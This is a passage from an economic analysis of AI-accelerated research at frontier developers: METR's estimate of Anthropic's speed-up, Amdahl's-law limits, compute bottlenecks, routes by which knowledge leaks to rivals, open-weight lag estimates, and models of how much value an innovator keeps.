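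If the two researchers each worked 40 hours at the $300 an hour assumed earlier, their week cost $24,000, so the agents got a much better score for somewhat less money. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all their own experiments and shared results. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Developers also want findings that work on the large models they sell, and this method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's.

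### Better models

The best evidence for the last step comes from outside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on more than eleven weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free model access for the analysis.

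METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

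When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR considered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one.

METR saw the internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason the trend sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the jump in ability with Mythos Preview might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. Training compute had been growing for years, so the earlier trend already included the effect of that growth. It could explain a faster trend only if it had started growing faster too.

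METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The speed-up compared with having no AI would be somewhat higher, because Anthropic's staff already had some AI help in 2024 and 2025.

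Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

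Brinsa treats the difference between the two versions as the main issue. It hardly matters for judging the economics, because the uncertainty in all these estimates is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2. It matters more for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed that threshold already.

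The estimate is higher when it includes unreleased models. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 because it also had data from newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these (METR's Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) finished training between July and October. An outsider working only from released models would have found less acceleration, so the head start a developer gets from exclusive use is harder to see from outside.

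METR lists reasons why even 1.9 could mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in work that is harder to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But the pace could soon exceed METR's estimate if AI takes over more research tasks. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

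### Why a company speeds up less than its staff

In October, Anthropic's staff said they were 12 times as productive, while the company's models improved about twice as fast. The staff are probably exaggerating, but both figures could be true. Research has many stages, and speeding up one leaves the others as slow as before, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Suppose a project would take one year without AI. Let s be the share of that year spent on work that AI accelerates, and let k be how many times faster that work becomes. The rest still takes 1 − s of a year, and the accelerated work now takes s/k. The overall speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

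overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half of the work four times as fast, s = 0.5 and k = 4. A one-year project then takes half a year plus an eighth of a year, or 0.625 years, so the overall speed-up is 1.6. Even if the accelerated half took no time, the company would only double its speed.

| Share of work accelerated (s) | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 12 | Accelerated work takes no time |
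|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.08 | 5.71 | 10.00 |

The first and last rows use shares from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. If Claude had sped up only the 26% of the work that it leads, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1.35, however fast that work became. Doubling the speed of the 90% of work in which Claude at least collaborates would do more, giving an overall speed-up of 1.82. These shares correspond only roughly to s, because Anthropic measured shares of the work its staff do now, while s refers to time spent before AI arrived.

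The formula can also be used to work out s from the speed-ups of the staff and the company. If staff really are 12 times as fast at the work AI helps with, and the company is twice as fast overall, then s is about 55%. The other 45% of the original work now takes up 91% of the project's time, so making the accelerated part infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2. If staff are really four times as fast, s is about 67% and the limit is 3. How much room a doubling leaves for further gains therefore depends on how much employees exaggerate their speed-up.

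The formula is exact only when the stages follow one another and the amount of work stays the same. Neither condition fully holds at an AI company. When code takes little effort to write, researchers try more variants at once, and newer models can do tasks that older ones couldn't, which increases s.

Faster work at one stage can also create more work at the next. If an engineer spends four days writing code and one day reviewing it, making the writing eight times as fast cuts the job to a day and a half, two thirds of which is review. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code.

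Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it merges. When the company looked back at past failures of claude.ai, it found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. People or other tests would still have had to find the rest.

### Compute and judgement as the slow parts

Some stages of research depend more on machines than on people. An agent can write the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of the two days a researcher would need, but if the training run takes a week, the result arrives after a week and ten minutes instead of nine days. If every researcher has five times as many experiments ready, most experiments must wait for chips. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a forum post, notes that making an AI company's labour five times as fast need not make its research five times as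 fast, because labour is only one of the inputs.

OpenAI described in unusual detail how its researchers use scarce chips. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. The total therefore fell by only about 2%.

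Researchers evidently had other experiments ready for almost all the chips that became free, which fits a company with more ideas than compute. This doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, since a researcher may as well run a mediocre experiment on a chip that would otherwise sit idle. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks diminish.

AI can partly relieve a shortage of compute. A model that finds a bug before a run starts saves the chip time that the failed run would have used, and one that makes training code more efficient lets the same chips do more. Models can therefore still speed up research when compute is short, although the shortage slows it.

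Better choices save compute too, because a researcher who picks the right experiment first doesn't have to run the others. Anthropic still sees people as better than models at judging which problems matter and which results to trust. It tested this judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models were shown the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Opus 4.5's choice was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

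Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when researchers chose badly and 20% when they chose well, it would beat them overall only if at least 68% of their decisions were bad. For now, the model is probably more useful for giving researchers a second opinion when they suspect they have gone wrong.

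Anthropic argues that coming up with important new ideas matters less than it seems, because such ideas are years apart and most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that kind of work. But if Anthropic is right, progress depends even more on how many experiments a company can run, and therefore on how much compute it has.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that matters most for predicting further progress, including whether one speed-up will lead to another.

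### What a credible outside measurement would need

Randomly choosing which teams may use the newest model would avoid relying on opinions about the speedup, but the comparison could overstate the company's gain because its teams share the same chips. Suppose two teams each normally use 50 units of compute, and the one with the new model prepares three times as many experiments as the other. If the company allocates chips by demand, that team gets 75 units and the other gets 25. The first team now runs three times as many experiments as the second, although the company runs no more in total than before.

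A trial comparing teams with and without the model would need to give each team a fixed amount of compute, including whatever its agents use. It would also have to last long enough for ideas to succeed or fail in large models. People who didn't know which team had used the model should judge the findings by criteria set before the trial began. The trial would be expensive, and a developer that believed its best model sped up research would be reluctant to deny it to half its researchers for months.

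METR's approach of comparing a company with its own past takes fewer resources and covers everything the company does. But many things changed at once, so METR could only make an informed guess at how much of the acceleration AI caused. Data from several developers would help, because they adopted strong models at different times and had different amounts of compute. If progress accelerated at each company soon after its staff got a much better model, that would be stronger evidence that AI was the cause. METR has obtained this kind of access before, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models for a report on the risks of AI agents, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

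Other researchers would also need to be able to check the result. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

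His reason is plausible, since the best evidence of what speeds up research would also show others how to do it. But keeping that evidence confidential leaves the public relying on one small team's reading of ambiguous data. A second independent team could make its own estimate from the same material before seeing METR's, under the same confidentiality, so Anthropic would not have to publish its methods. If the two estimates differed widely, outsiders would learn how much the figure of two depends on who did the analysis.

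## How knowledge and capability leave the company

Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence confidential because it might show other developers how to speed up their own work. Rivals can also learn by studying the company's products, reading its papers, hiring its researchers or finding the same methods themselves, and thieves can break in. Keeping a model internal stops rivals from learning by using it, but does much less to stop them from learning through people or their own research.

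How knowledge or capability leaves a company also affects what a rival gains. A rival that trains its own model on the answers of the company's model can acquire some of that model's abilities without learning how the company produced them. Hiring one of the company's researchers gives the rival knowledge of methods, but not the model itself.

### Secrecy and head starts in older industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American manufacturers on how quickly technical information reached their rivals. On average, rivals learned within about 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. The second figure is probably shorter because it is measured from a later point, when there are details to leak.

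Rivals then have to turn what they know into something that works. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 manufacturing industries. In 84 of the 129 industries with data on copying times, the typical estimate for copying a major new unpatented process was one to three years. For an ordinary one, the most common estimate was six months to a year. Copying was also expensive, with the most common estimate for either kind of process at 51% to 75% of the innovator's research and development spending.

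The managers also rated ways of protecting an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new manufacturing processes, which a company can hide inside its factory, a head start over competitors scored 5.1, secrecy 4.3 and patents 3.5. For new products, which a company has to show to customers, a head start scored 5.4, patents 4.3 and secrecy 3.6.

A frontier model can be a product or a process. Once it is on sale, it is a product that rivals can buy and examine. When staff use an unreleased model to build the next one, it works more like a factory process, and customers see only the result. Keeping a model internal therefore moves it from products, which managers thought secrecy protected badly, to processes, which they thought it protected fairly well.

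Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, found that secrecy had become more important. They surveyed 1,478 industrial research laboratories in 1994 and asked what share of innovations each method of protection had worked for. Secrecy and a head start had each worked for just over half of product innovations. Among the 33 industries they could compare with the earlier survey, secrecy ranked first or second for products in none in 1983 and in 24 in 1994. Cohen and colleagues did not know why. Their percentages count every innovation equally, though a few may account for most of the value.

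All three studies rely on what companies reported about themselves. AI also differs from manufacturing in ways that could make leaks matter more or less. A model's parameters are a file, so a thief can take an exact working copy, which nobody can do with a chemical plant. But AI developers replace their products much faster, often within months. A training method that took a year to leak might be out of date by the time rivals had it.

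Levin and colleagues also asked how companies learned about rivals' technology. Each method they listed has an equivalent in AI, and exclusive use affects some much more than others.

| Way of learning | Score for processes | Score for products | Equivalent in AI | Open to rivals while the model is internal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.8 | 5.0 | Finding the same technique | Yes |
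| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 | Paying for access to the model | Only for partners the developer chooses |
| Taking the product apart | 4.1 | 4.8 | Testing the model and distilling it | Almost entirely closed |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 | Research papers and system cards | As far as the developer publishes |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 | The same | Yes |
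| Reading patents | 3.9 | 4.0 | The same | As far as the developer applies for patents |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 | The same | Yes |

### Copying a model through its answers

As soon as a developer releases a model, rivals can test it on their own problems, see what it has become good at and change their research plans. They learn what is possible, though not how the developer did it. They can also use the model as a tool in their own research.

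In distillation, a rival writes many questions and tasks, sends them to the leading model (the teacher) and stores the answers, along with any visible reasoning. It then trains its own model (the student) to produce similar answers. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, although the rival never sees the teacher's parameters, training data or code.

Collecting a model's answers can be cheap. Google has complained about an actor that allegedly prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, 100,000 answers would cost $8,000 at November's top public price of $40 per million tokens.

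A company that distills another company's model still needs compute of its own. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai, makes some of the best open-weight models. Distillation could help explain how it keeps up with so little compute, but so could published research or more efficient training.

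American developers accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. In February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that it had found sustained and sophisticated attempts at distillation by actors in China and Russia, according to iPress.ua's *Модель, яка "лякає"*, which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of extracting large amounts of data through systematic queries while hiding the queries' origin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now share information on how to stop the practice. One estimate from US officials is that it costs American companies billions of dollars in profit a year.

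The companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in portraying cheaper competitors' models as copies. Critics call these companies hypocritical because writers and artists have sued them for training on their work without permission. To find out how much of a student model's ability came from the teacher model, someone would have to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers and compare the two. A count of suspicious queries, even a reliable one, would not measure this.

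A rival can't collect answers from a model it can't query, so exclusive use closes this route almost completely. Bloomberg's report suggests that restricting Claude Mythos Preview may have helped Anthropic in this way too, whatever its main reason was. But developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. If a developer sells a small model distilled from a larger internal one, a rival can distil the small model in turn and acquire some of the internal model's abilities.

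### Papers and published results

A paper can spread a method faster than any other legal route. If it explains a training technique in enough detail, a rival with enough compute can try the technique the same day. A developer that keeps a model internal may still publish its methods.

Some companies choose not to patent inventions because they fear teaching their competitors, and Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for much the same reason. In the 1994 survey, 24% of respondents gave the information disclosed in a patent application as their main reason for not patenting an invention. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

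One company's redactions aren't enough to show that frontier developers publish less than they used to. Counting papers wouldn't show whether they do either, because a company can publish more papers while leaving out the most important details. For example, a rival could read every proof that OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model helped produce without learning how OpenAI trained the model.

A published result can reveal more than its publisher intended. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So if a developer finds a flaw with a powerful internal model, the public fix may be enough for someone with a weaker model to exploit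 the flaw.

### Staff who talk or change jobs

Engineers at competing companies can share a good deal of know-how without changing jobs. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) describes how they trade it informally. A specialist with a problem can spend time and money solving it herself or ask a peer elsewhere who has probably solved it already. The people most likely to know the answer often work for competitors that make similar products. Von Hippel found that engineers in at least one industry were almost uniformly willing to help.

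In 43 of the 130 industries that Levin and colleagues surveyed, these personal contacts were the most important way of learning about rivals' new processes. Managers in those industries rated hiring a rival's researchers at 5.1, against an average of 4.0 across the whole sample. Frontier AI may well resemble those industries, since a few companies compete for people with the same specialised skills.

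A researcher who moves to another company can immediately use what she remembers, although confidentiality agreements may forbid some of it. The most valuable thing she knows is often what failed. Suppose a rival has ten plausible ways to fix a training problem, only one works, and each costs $2 million to test. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 tests on average and cost $11 million. A new colleague who knows which one works would save the rival $9 million.

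A researcher who leaves the company loses access to its internal models. If she relied on one that her new employer can't match, she may get less done in the new job. As AI agents run more of the experiments, more of the detailed knowledge may also be in the company's records instead of in anyone's memory. Rivals might then learn less by hiring the company's staff, but that is a guess. It is hard to find good data on how often frontier researchers move between companies and what their new employers learn from them.

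A developer that keeps a model to itself still leaves this route open, because its staff know how they built the model. It can limit the loss by sharing that knowledge with fewer people, but this also makes its own research harder. AI Frontiers notes that strict security can slow development and put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

### Rivals who find the same thing

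Managers in the 1983 survey rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology. One manager explained that even when this research duplicated a competitor's work, it could help a company with its own, different projects.

Independent discovery may be especially common in AI because frontier developers read the same public research and test their models on many of the same benchmarks. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, a rival that scales up a similar system will probably run into many of the same faults and find similar fixes.

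Mythos Preview is a possible example. Two days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing its own product with advanced cybersecurity abilities, also for selected partners. OpenAI could hardly have built it in two days by copying Mythos Preview, so the two companies must have done much of the work in parallel, though staff contacts or earlier public research may have helped both.

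Announcing that an internal model can do something new can help rivals rediscover how to do it sooner, even if the developer releases nothing else. Rivals then know that the goal is achievable and can justify using more compute to pursue it. Staying silent would better protect the developer's head start, but it would also mean giving up publicity that might attract investors, customers and staff.

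### Partners, suppliers and thieves

Releasing a model only to selected partners partly reopens the routes that exclusive internal use closes. Partners see the model's answers from the first day and could in principle distil it by training their own models on those answers. But the developer knows who the partners are, so it can monitor their use and sue them. OpenAI has less chance of enforcing its terms against users in China who reach its models through hidden channels.

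Suppliers are hard to exclude because even an internal model runs on chips, cloud services and software from other companies. Some suppliers may learn how much compute a developer uses or what it needs its hardware to do. A flaw in a supplier's product can also let an intruder in. For this reason, according to AI Frontiers, the strongest protection would require checking every hardware component and software vendor.

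Theft or a leak can transfer a method, access to a model or the model itself. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models belonging to the developer xAI. Neither case involved theft of a model's parameters. A thief who took a model's parameters would have its whole capability at once, but would still need a lot of compute to run the model for many users.

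RAND, a research institute, rates the security of frontier AI programmes on a five-level scale. The first level protects against amateur hackers, and the fifth protects against the world's most capable attackers. In 2025, Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level, though it may have improved since.

Keeping a model internal can make stealing it more attractive. A rival can wait to buy access if a developer releases its best model within weeks, but if the model stays internal, anyone who wants to reach the frontier has to build an equivalent or steal it. A developer that holds a model back to protect its lead therefore has more reason to spend money on security.

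### How far behind the followers are

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how quickly knowledge and capability spread through all these routes combined. The gap also depends on the open-weight developers' own inventions and compute, so it doesn't measure leakage alone.

From January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the latest date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better.

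The result depends on what "clearly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, which came out in April 2026, can therefore count as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, even though Kimi scores 151.6 and Gemini scores 153.5. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

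Open-weight models are further behind on some kinds of work. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best of them at cybersecurity tasks, was six to seven months behind closed models. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap is closing. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that it is decreasing drastically. Epoch's estimates rose slightly, from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026). The AI newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on the same index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with no clear trend.

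A lag of a few months may already be too small to matter to many customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

But benchmarks can make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. According to the forum post *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same factor applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. Part of the difference may come from the outside hosting services that private testers often use, which can make open models perform worse. Interconnects adds that Epoch's index tests models in a simple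 standard setup, not inside tools such as Claude Code, which some models have trained with.

All these estimates also compare models that outsiders can test, so they miss the time a closed model spent inside the company before release. The distance between two companies is

measured lag + leader's release lag − follower's release lag

Suppose an open-weight model has just matched a closed model that was released four months ago. Suppose also that the closed model's developer had used it internally for three months before release, roughly the minimum for models of Mythos Preview's class. The closed developer therefore reached this level seven months ago. If the open-weight developer used its own model for a month before publishing it, that developer reached the level one month ago and is six months behind. If the closed developer never releases a model, outsiders have no score to compare and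 can't calculate the lag.

Even an accurate lag describes only the past. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two differ if the companies improve at different speeds. Suppose the leader gained eight points on Epoch's index over the past four months, and the follower now has the score the leader had four months ago. If the follower gains one point a month, it will need eight months to reach the leader's present score, twice the measured lag. A leader whose internal model speeds up its research could therefore pull further ahead even while the measured lag still looks short.

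## How much of the gain the developer keeps, and for how long

Rivals a few months behind a leading developer will eventually discover or copy most of what it learns. The leader's earnings from an innovation therefore depend on how much of the innovation's useful life passes before rivals have it, and how much of the value the leader can keep during that time.

### What innovators have kept in the past

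Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American businesses kept about 2.2% of the value of their technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Buyers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. Nordhaus couldn't observe the value of individual inventions, so he inferred the share from how prices and profits moved with productivity. He estimated that an innovator at first keeps about 7% of the value, and that its extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up.

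In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) studied what an extra dollar of research earns and who receives it. A company's research can help other companies that use similar technology and hurt those that sell to the same customers. Using data on American companies from 1981 to 2001, they measured how close each pair of companies was in both respects. They put the social return at about 55% and the private return at about 21%. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the analysis to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and found that the social return was about four times the private one.

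These ratios look much better for innovators than Nordhaus's 2.2%, mainly because they measure something different. Bloom and his colleagues counted what research added to companies' output, which misses much of what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Their measure of private return also includes sales a company takes from its rivals, which add nothing to total output. Frontier AI developers use similar technology and sell to the same customers, so both effects are probably large among them.

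AI products already on sale seem to follow the old pattern. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) think developers' revenue is probably only a small share of the value their models create. They cite online experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much money people would want to give up AI chatbots. The value to users beyond what they paid was substantially more than the companies' revenue.

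Internal use could break this pattern because there is no buyer. A customer who would pay $100 for a tool and gets it for $20 gains $80 of value. When the developer's own researchers use the tool, the company keeps the whole benefit, at least at first. Rivals also can't examine the tool, which removes one of the ways they normally catch up.

### A simple model of the retained share

A simple model with assumed numbers can illustrate how much of the gain the developer keeps over an innovation's lifetime.

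A developer finds a new training technique that produces the same value every month until something better replaces it. The technique becomes obsolete at a monthly rate d, and others obtain it at a monthly rate m. The developer keeps a share a of the value while no one else has the technique and a share b once others do.

On average, the technique is useful for 1/d months. It is both useful and exclusive for only 1/(d + m) months, because either event can end that period. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the part of its useful life during which the developer alone has it, d/(d + m). Hence

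retained share = b + (a − b) × d/(d + m)

Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, which suggests m = 1/4. If the developer keeps all the value at first (a = 1) and a tenth once others have the technique (b = 0.1), its share depends on how long the technique lasts. With an average life of a year (d = 1/12), the developer has the technique exclusively for three of the twelve months and keeps 32.5% of the total value. With an average life of four months (d = 1/4), the developer keeps 55%.

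| Average useful life | Others obtain it after 2 months | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| 12 months | 22.9% | 32.5% | 55.0% |
| 36 months | 14.7% | 19.0% | 32.5% |

The last column roughly matches the one year that manufacturers in Mansfield's study thought technical details took to leak. A frontier developer's techniques may spread faster, but they also go out of date faster.

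When a technique becomes obsolete sooner, the developer keeps a larger share of the gain, because less of the technique's useful life remains when others get it. But the developer earns less money. If the technique is worth $1 million a month, the developer keeps $3.9 million of $12 million when it lasts a year, and $2.2 million of $4 million when it lasts four months.

The reason a technique becomes obsolete also matters. A developer whose next technique builds on the old one still benefits from having had the old one first. The model leaves out that benefit because it treats each innovation separately.

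The result isn't very sensitive to b. Lowering it to Nordhaus's 2.2% reduces the retained share in the one-year case from 32.5% to 26.7%. The assumption that a = 1 matters more, and that value is probably too high. A secret technique that makes models cheaper to run can lower prices, so customers may benefit even if no other developer learns how it works. If customers received half of the value from the start, the developer would keep 20% overall.

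Nordhaus's innovators kept so little mainly because they started with a small share of the value. His figures fit the same formula with a = 7%, b = 0 and m = 20% a year, if d is about 9% a year. An innovator that started with all of the value and lost it at the same rate would keep about 31%. So if developers do keep more of the gain from internal use than past innovators kept, the main reason would be their larger starting share, even if rivals catch up as quickly as before.

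### When more users create more value

The total value of a non-rival good such as knowledge usually changes with the number of people who use it, but the technique's total value is fixed in the model.

If the technique is worth $1 million a month while only its developer has it, and $5 million a month once other companies and their customers benefit too, the expected total rises to $48 million. This assumes that the technique stays useful for a year on average and that others take an average of four months to obtain it. The exclusive period accounts for $3 million of the total and the period afterwards for $45 million. The developer keeps $7.5 million, which is nearly twice as much as before, although its share falls from 32.5% to about 16%.

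The developer would still prefer to keep the technique secret. Perfect secrecy would earn it $12 million over the year, which would also be the total gain to everyone. Sharing the technique immediately would raise the total to $60 million, but the developer would keep only a tenth of that, or $6 million. If the developer keeps the whole gain while the technique is exclusive and a fraction b once it is shared, sharing earns it more only when wider use multiplies the total gain by more than 1/b. That threshold is ten here, and about 45 if the developer keeps only Nordhaus's 2.2%.

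But wider use takes time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A technique that goes out of date in four months may therefore never reach most of the companies that could have used it.

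This delay matters less for innovations that reach customers inside a product they already use. If a developer finds a way to make its public model more accurate, customers can benefit on the day it updates the model, without learning anything about the technique.

### How long a head start lasts

Exclusive use of a model also gives the developer extra research progress. A rough estimate, in months of progress at the pace before AI help, is

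head start = (inside speed-up − outsiders' speed-up) × months of exclusive use

Suppose an internal model makes half of a developer's research work four times as fast, so that its research as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast. Outsiders have an older public model that makes the same half about 2.3 times as fast, so their research goes 1.4 times as fast. If the developer has exclusive use of its model for 3.5 months, it makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in 5.6 months without AI, and the outsiders make 4.9 months' worth. The developer's head start is 0.7 months, or about three weeks, of progress at the pre-AI pace, which the outsiders can make in about two weeks at their faster pace.

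If the developer had this advantage with three models a year and outsiders learned nothing from its work, it would gain about two months on them every year. It would gain much less on rivals with strong unreleased models of their own. If such a rival had a speed-up of 1.55, the head start from each model would be 0.175 months, or about five days.

The developer's lead over universities is larger because university researchers have to use public models and often can't afford to use them heavily. A university group with a speed-up of 1.2 would fall 1.4 months behind during the same 3.5 months of exclusive use. Matching the median OpenAI researcher's August usage of $600 a day would cost about $150,000 per person over 250 working days. Few research grants are likely to cover that for a whole group, so the university's disadvantage continues after the model's release.

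Universities also have fewer chips for running experiments, so faster coding helps them less. The formula leaves this out because it compares each group with its own earlier pace. In fields such as pure mathematics, which need few experiments, access to the model matters more, and a general release could close much more of the gap.

### AlphaEvolve's private and public gains

Google's AlphaEvolve system produced some gains that Google kept and others that anyone could use. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

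When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it had already been using one of the system's results in its data centres for more than a year. The result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. For every $100 billion of equipment, that saves Google from buying about $700 million of capacity. The rule suits Google's own mix of jobs, so few others could use it even if they had it. In the model's terms, a is close to 1 and m is close to zero.

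AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. Google published the new method, and Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon published a 48-multiplication version that doesn't need complex numbers. Google got publicity but has no way to charge people who use the method.

The system's design also spread quickly. Google described it in enough detail for programmers to release an open imitation, OpenEvolve, within weeks. OpenEvolve's users can look for savings in their own data centres, but they still need a good model, a reliable automatic test and enough compute to try many versions. Google had also been benefiting from its own saving for more than a year when OpenEvolve was released.

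AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, also made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, making its successors slightly cheaper to train. A developer could use such savings to train a better model, which might then find larger savings.

### Whether a lead compounds

Stix and colleagues argue that this kind of loop could create a "winner takes all" dynamic. The first company to automate its AI researchers would do research faster and build a better automated researcher, which would speed up its research further. The companies furthest ahead would therefore be most able to increase their lead.

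Using its own models to speed up research doesn't by itself lengthen a developer's lead. If two companies have equal compute and equally good staff, and one is three months ahead, whatever the leader's model does for its research today, the follower's model will do for the follower in three months. The lead stays at three months, even if both companies are accelerating.

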